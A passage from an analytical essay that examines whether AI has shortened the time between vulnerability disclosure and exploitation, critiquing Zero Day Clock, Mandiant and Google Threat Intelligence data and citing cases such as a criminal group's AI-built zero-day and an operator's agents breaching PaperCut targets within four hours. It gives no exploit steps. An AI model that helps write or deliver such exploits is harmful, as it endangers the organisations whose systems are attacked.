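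The Zero Day Clock's medians fell even earlier. Resilient Cyber reports them as 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024. If those figures are right, the median was already so short by 2024 that the agents of 2025 and 2026 could hardly have reduced it further.

They may not be right. Jericho maintains Flashpoint's vulnerability database, which competes with the sources the Zero Day Clock uses, but the criticisms are specific. Few organisations kept records of exploitation in 2018, so the early data are sparse. The site also gave two definitions of its measure, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with an available exploit. According to one of its descriptions, the calculation excludes proofs of concept, but the site's method page includes the dates people posted them online.

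Another problem is that the site counts from the day a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database, which may be later than the real disclosure. Suppose a company announces a flaw on the 1st of the month, attackers exploit it on the 5th, and the database entry appears on the 10th. The attack came four days after disclosure, but the site would record it as five days before and classify the flaw as a zero-day. This may help explain why, according to Jericho, the site counted 320 zero-days in 2024 and Flashpoint counted 89.

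Mandiant's early figures are harder to dismiss. Duo quotes Mandiant researchers as saying that the ratio of N-days to zero-days was almost the same in 2021 and 2022 as in the preceding period, so a growing share of zero-days can't explain the fall from 44 days to 32. Attackers may really have become faster, well before language models could have helped them much.

Public exploit code may be one reason the time has fallen. Flashpoint attributes much of the fall in its own figures to researchers who publish working exploits, which attackers can combine with tools that scan the internet for vulnerable machines. In leaked chats, members of the BlackBasta ransomware group mentioned 65 CVEs, 54 of which were already known to have been exploited. A group that reuses other people's exploits can attack within hours of disclosure.

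People published exploits quickly long before AI agents could. An older Palo Alto Networks study of 11,079 public exploits found that 14% came out before the patch and another 23% within a week after it.

Changes in the market and in detection could also lower the averages. If more groups bought zero-days from brokers, the mean would fall even if exploit writers worked at the same speed. Better detection has a similar effect. In the earlier example, investigators who found older traces of an attack could change the delay from −30 days to −120, which would lower the mean even if attackers had not sped up. TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* reports that improved detection may have raised the zero-day counts. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that the date of the first attack is often secret, or known only to the month or quarter, so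 some of Mandiant's dates are estimates.

AI may have helped shorten the time from disclosure to attack after 2024, but the long-term trend isn't good evidence that it did, because that time was already falling steeply before then.

### Google's attempt to isolate the effect of AI

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published by Google's Threat Intelligence Group on 30 September 2026, examines discovery and exploitation separately. The researchers identified flaws that AI had probably discovered and compared them with other CVEs. They also counted how many flaws attackers exploited each month.

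Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the monthly averages. Subtracting the zero-days from the total gives the N-days:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws per month. Zero-days increased less, and much of their increase came in August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. A jump that large would be very unlikely if zero-days appeared independently of one another, but attackers often use several in one campaign, so a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

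We would expect N-day exploitation to rise if AI had made it easier to turn patches into exploits, as laboratory tests suggest it has. But Google didn't observe how attackers wrote most of these exploits. According to a news article in The Record (Greig, 2026), the researchers say only that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to analyse patches with AI than to discover new zero-days. The monthly counts also don't include the time between disclosure and attack, so they can't show that attacks came sooner.

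Attackers also had many more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In 2025, attackers exploited 127 of about 48,000 new CVEs, or 0.26%. By the end of August 2026 they had exploited 141, and CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs by late September, a share of about 0.21%. The true share is somewhat higher because the count of exploited flaws ends earlier than the count of new CVEs, and attackers may still exploit some of the newer flaws. Even so, these figures don't suggest that a new flaw was more likely to be exploited in 2026 than in 2025.

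AI may have led to more attacks without speeding up exploit writing, because defenders who use it publish more fixes for attackers to study. Google's data can't separate this effect from that of faster exploit writing.

The findings about discovery are clearer. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others, and 39% as low risk, compared with 69%. About 3% of each group was rated higher, so AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most serious.

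Google says this pattern probably arises largely because researchers often choose to point their agents at critical infrastructure. It also says public records miss many of the flaws AI finds, so AI probably found some of the flaws in the comparison group too.

Greig also reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google attributes this rise to more vendors being affected and to some vendors' announcements being clustered in time. An increase between two months may therefore partly reflect when companies publish.

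Google's main example of an AI-found flaw that attackers exploited is one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An agent built by the security company Hacktron discovered the flaw. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. This case shows that an AI discovery can lead to real attacks, but it doesn't show that any of the six groups used AI. Google calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

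### Attacks and discoveries seen directly

Individual cases can provide evidence that AI did the work, which the statistics lack. Google says it has seen attackers use language models to develop exploits and sellers advertise this ability in underground forums. In May 2026 it found a zero-day exploit that a criminal group had built with AI. The Next Web reports that the group planned to use the exploit on a large scale and that Google's discovery prevented this. These observations show that criminals use AI to write exploits, but they include no data on timing.

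In the August campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe, one operator's agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, published an account of the campaign, which targeted PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The four-hour figure is much closer to a measurement of development time than the industry averages are, because it is counted from when the agents started work rather than from a publication date. It also includes delivery, which laboratory tests usually leave out.

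But nobody knows how long the same operator would have taken without agents, and an attacker who already had a working exploit could have been just as quick. A single campaign also can't show how common such attacks are, and the campaigns that investigators can reconstruct may not be typical.

A short delay between disclosure and attack isn't by itself evidence that attackers used AI. Kiteworks' *Synack 2026* cites Amazon's observation that attackers exploited React2Shell, a flaw in the web library React, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. According to Help Net Security, attackers could exploit it by sending malicious web requests without logging in. Flaws of this kind may need little of the work that makes browser exploits slow to write, so skilled people could plausibly have exploited it within hours without AI.

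Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, came across a different kind of speedup in August 2026. Madhavapeddy had heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, and AI agents found it from that description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that an attacker could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch came out. The account shows that a vague description can now be useful to someone who has neither the patch nor an advisory, though it doesn't include how long the search took.

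The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, says open-source developers will need new processes if a flaw can become an exploit this fast. Some have already changed theirs. The Linux kernel developers, for example, moved AI-found flaws into the public process.

Rumours also complicate the statistics, because the recorded dates are the same whether an attacker bought the exploit, followed up a rumour or found the flaw alone. If an attacker had done what Madhavapeddy did and then used the flaw, Mandiant would have counted it as a zero-day with a negative time to exploit. AI could therefore push the mean further below zero even if attackers bought no more zero-days and found no more flaws without a hint.
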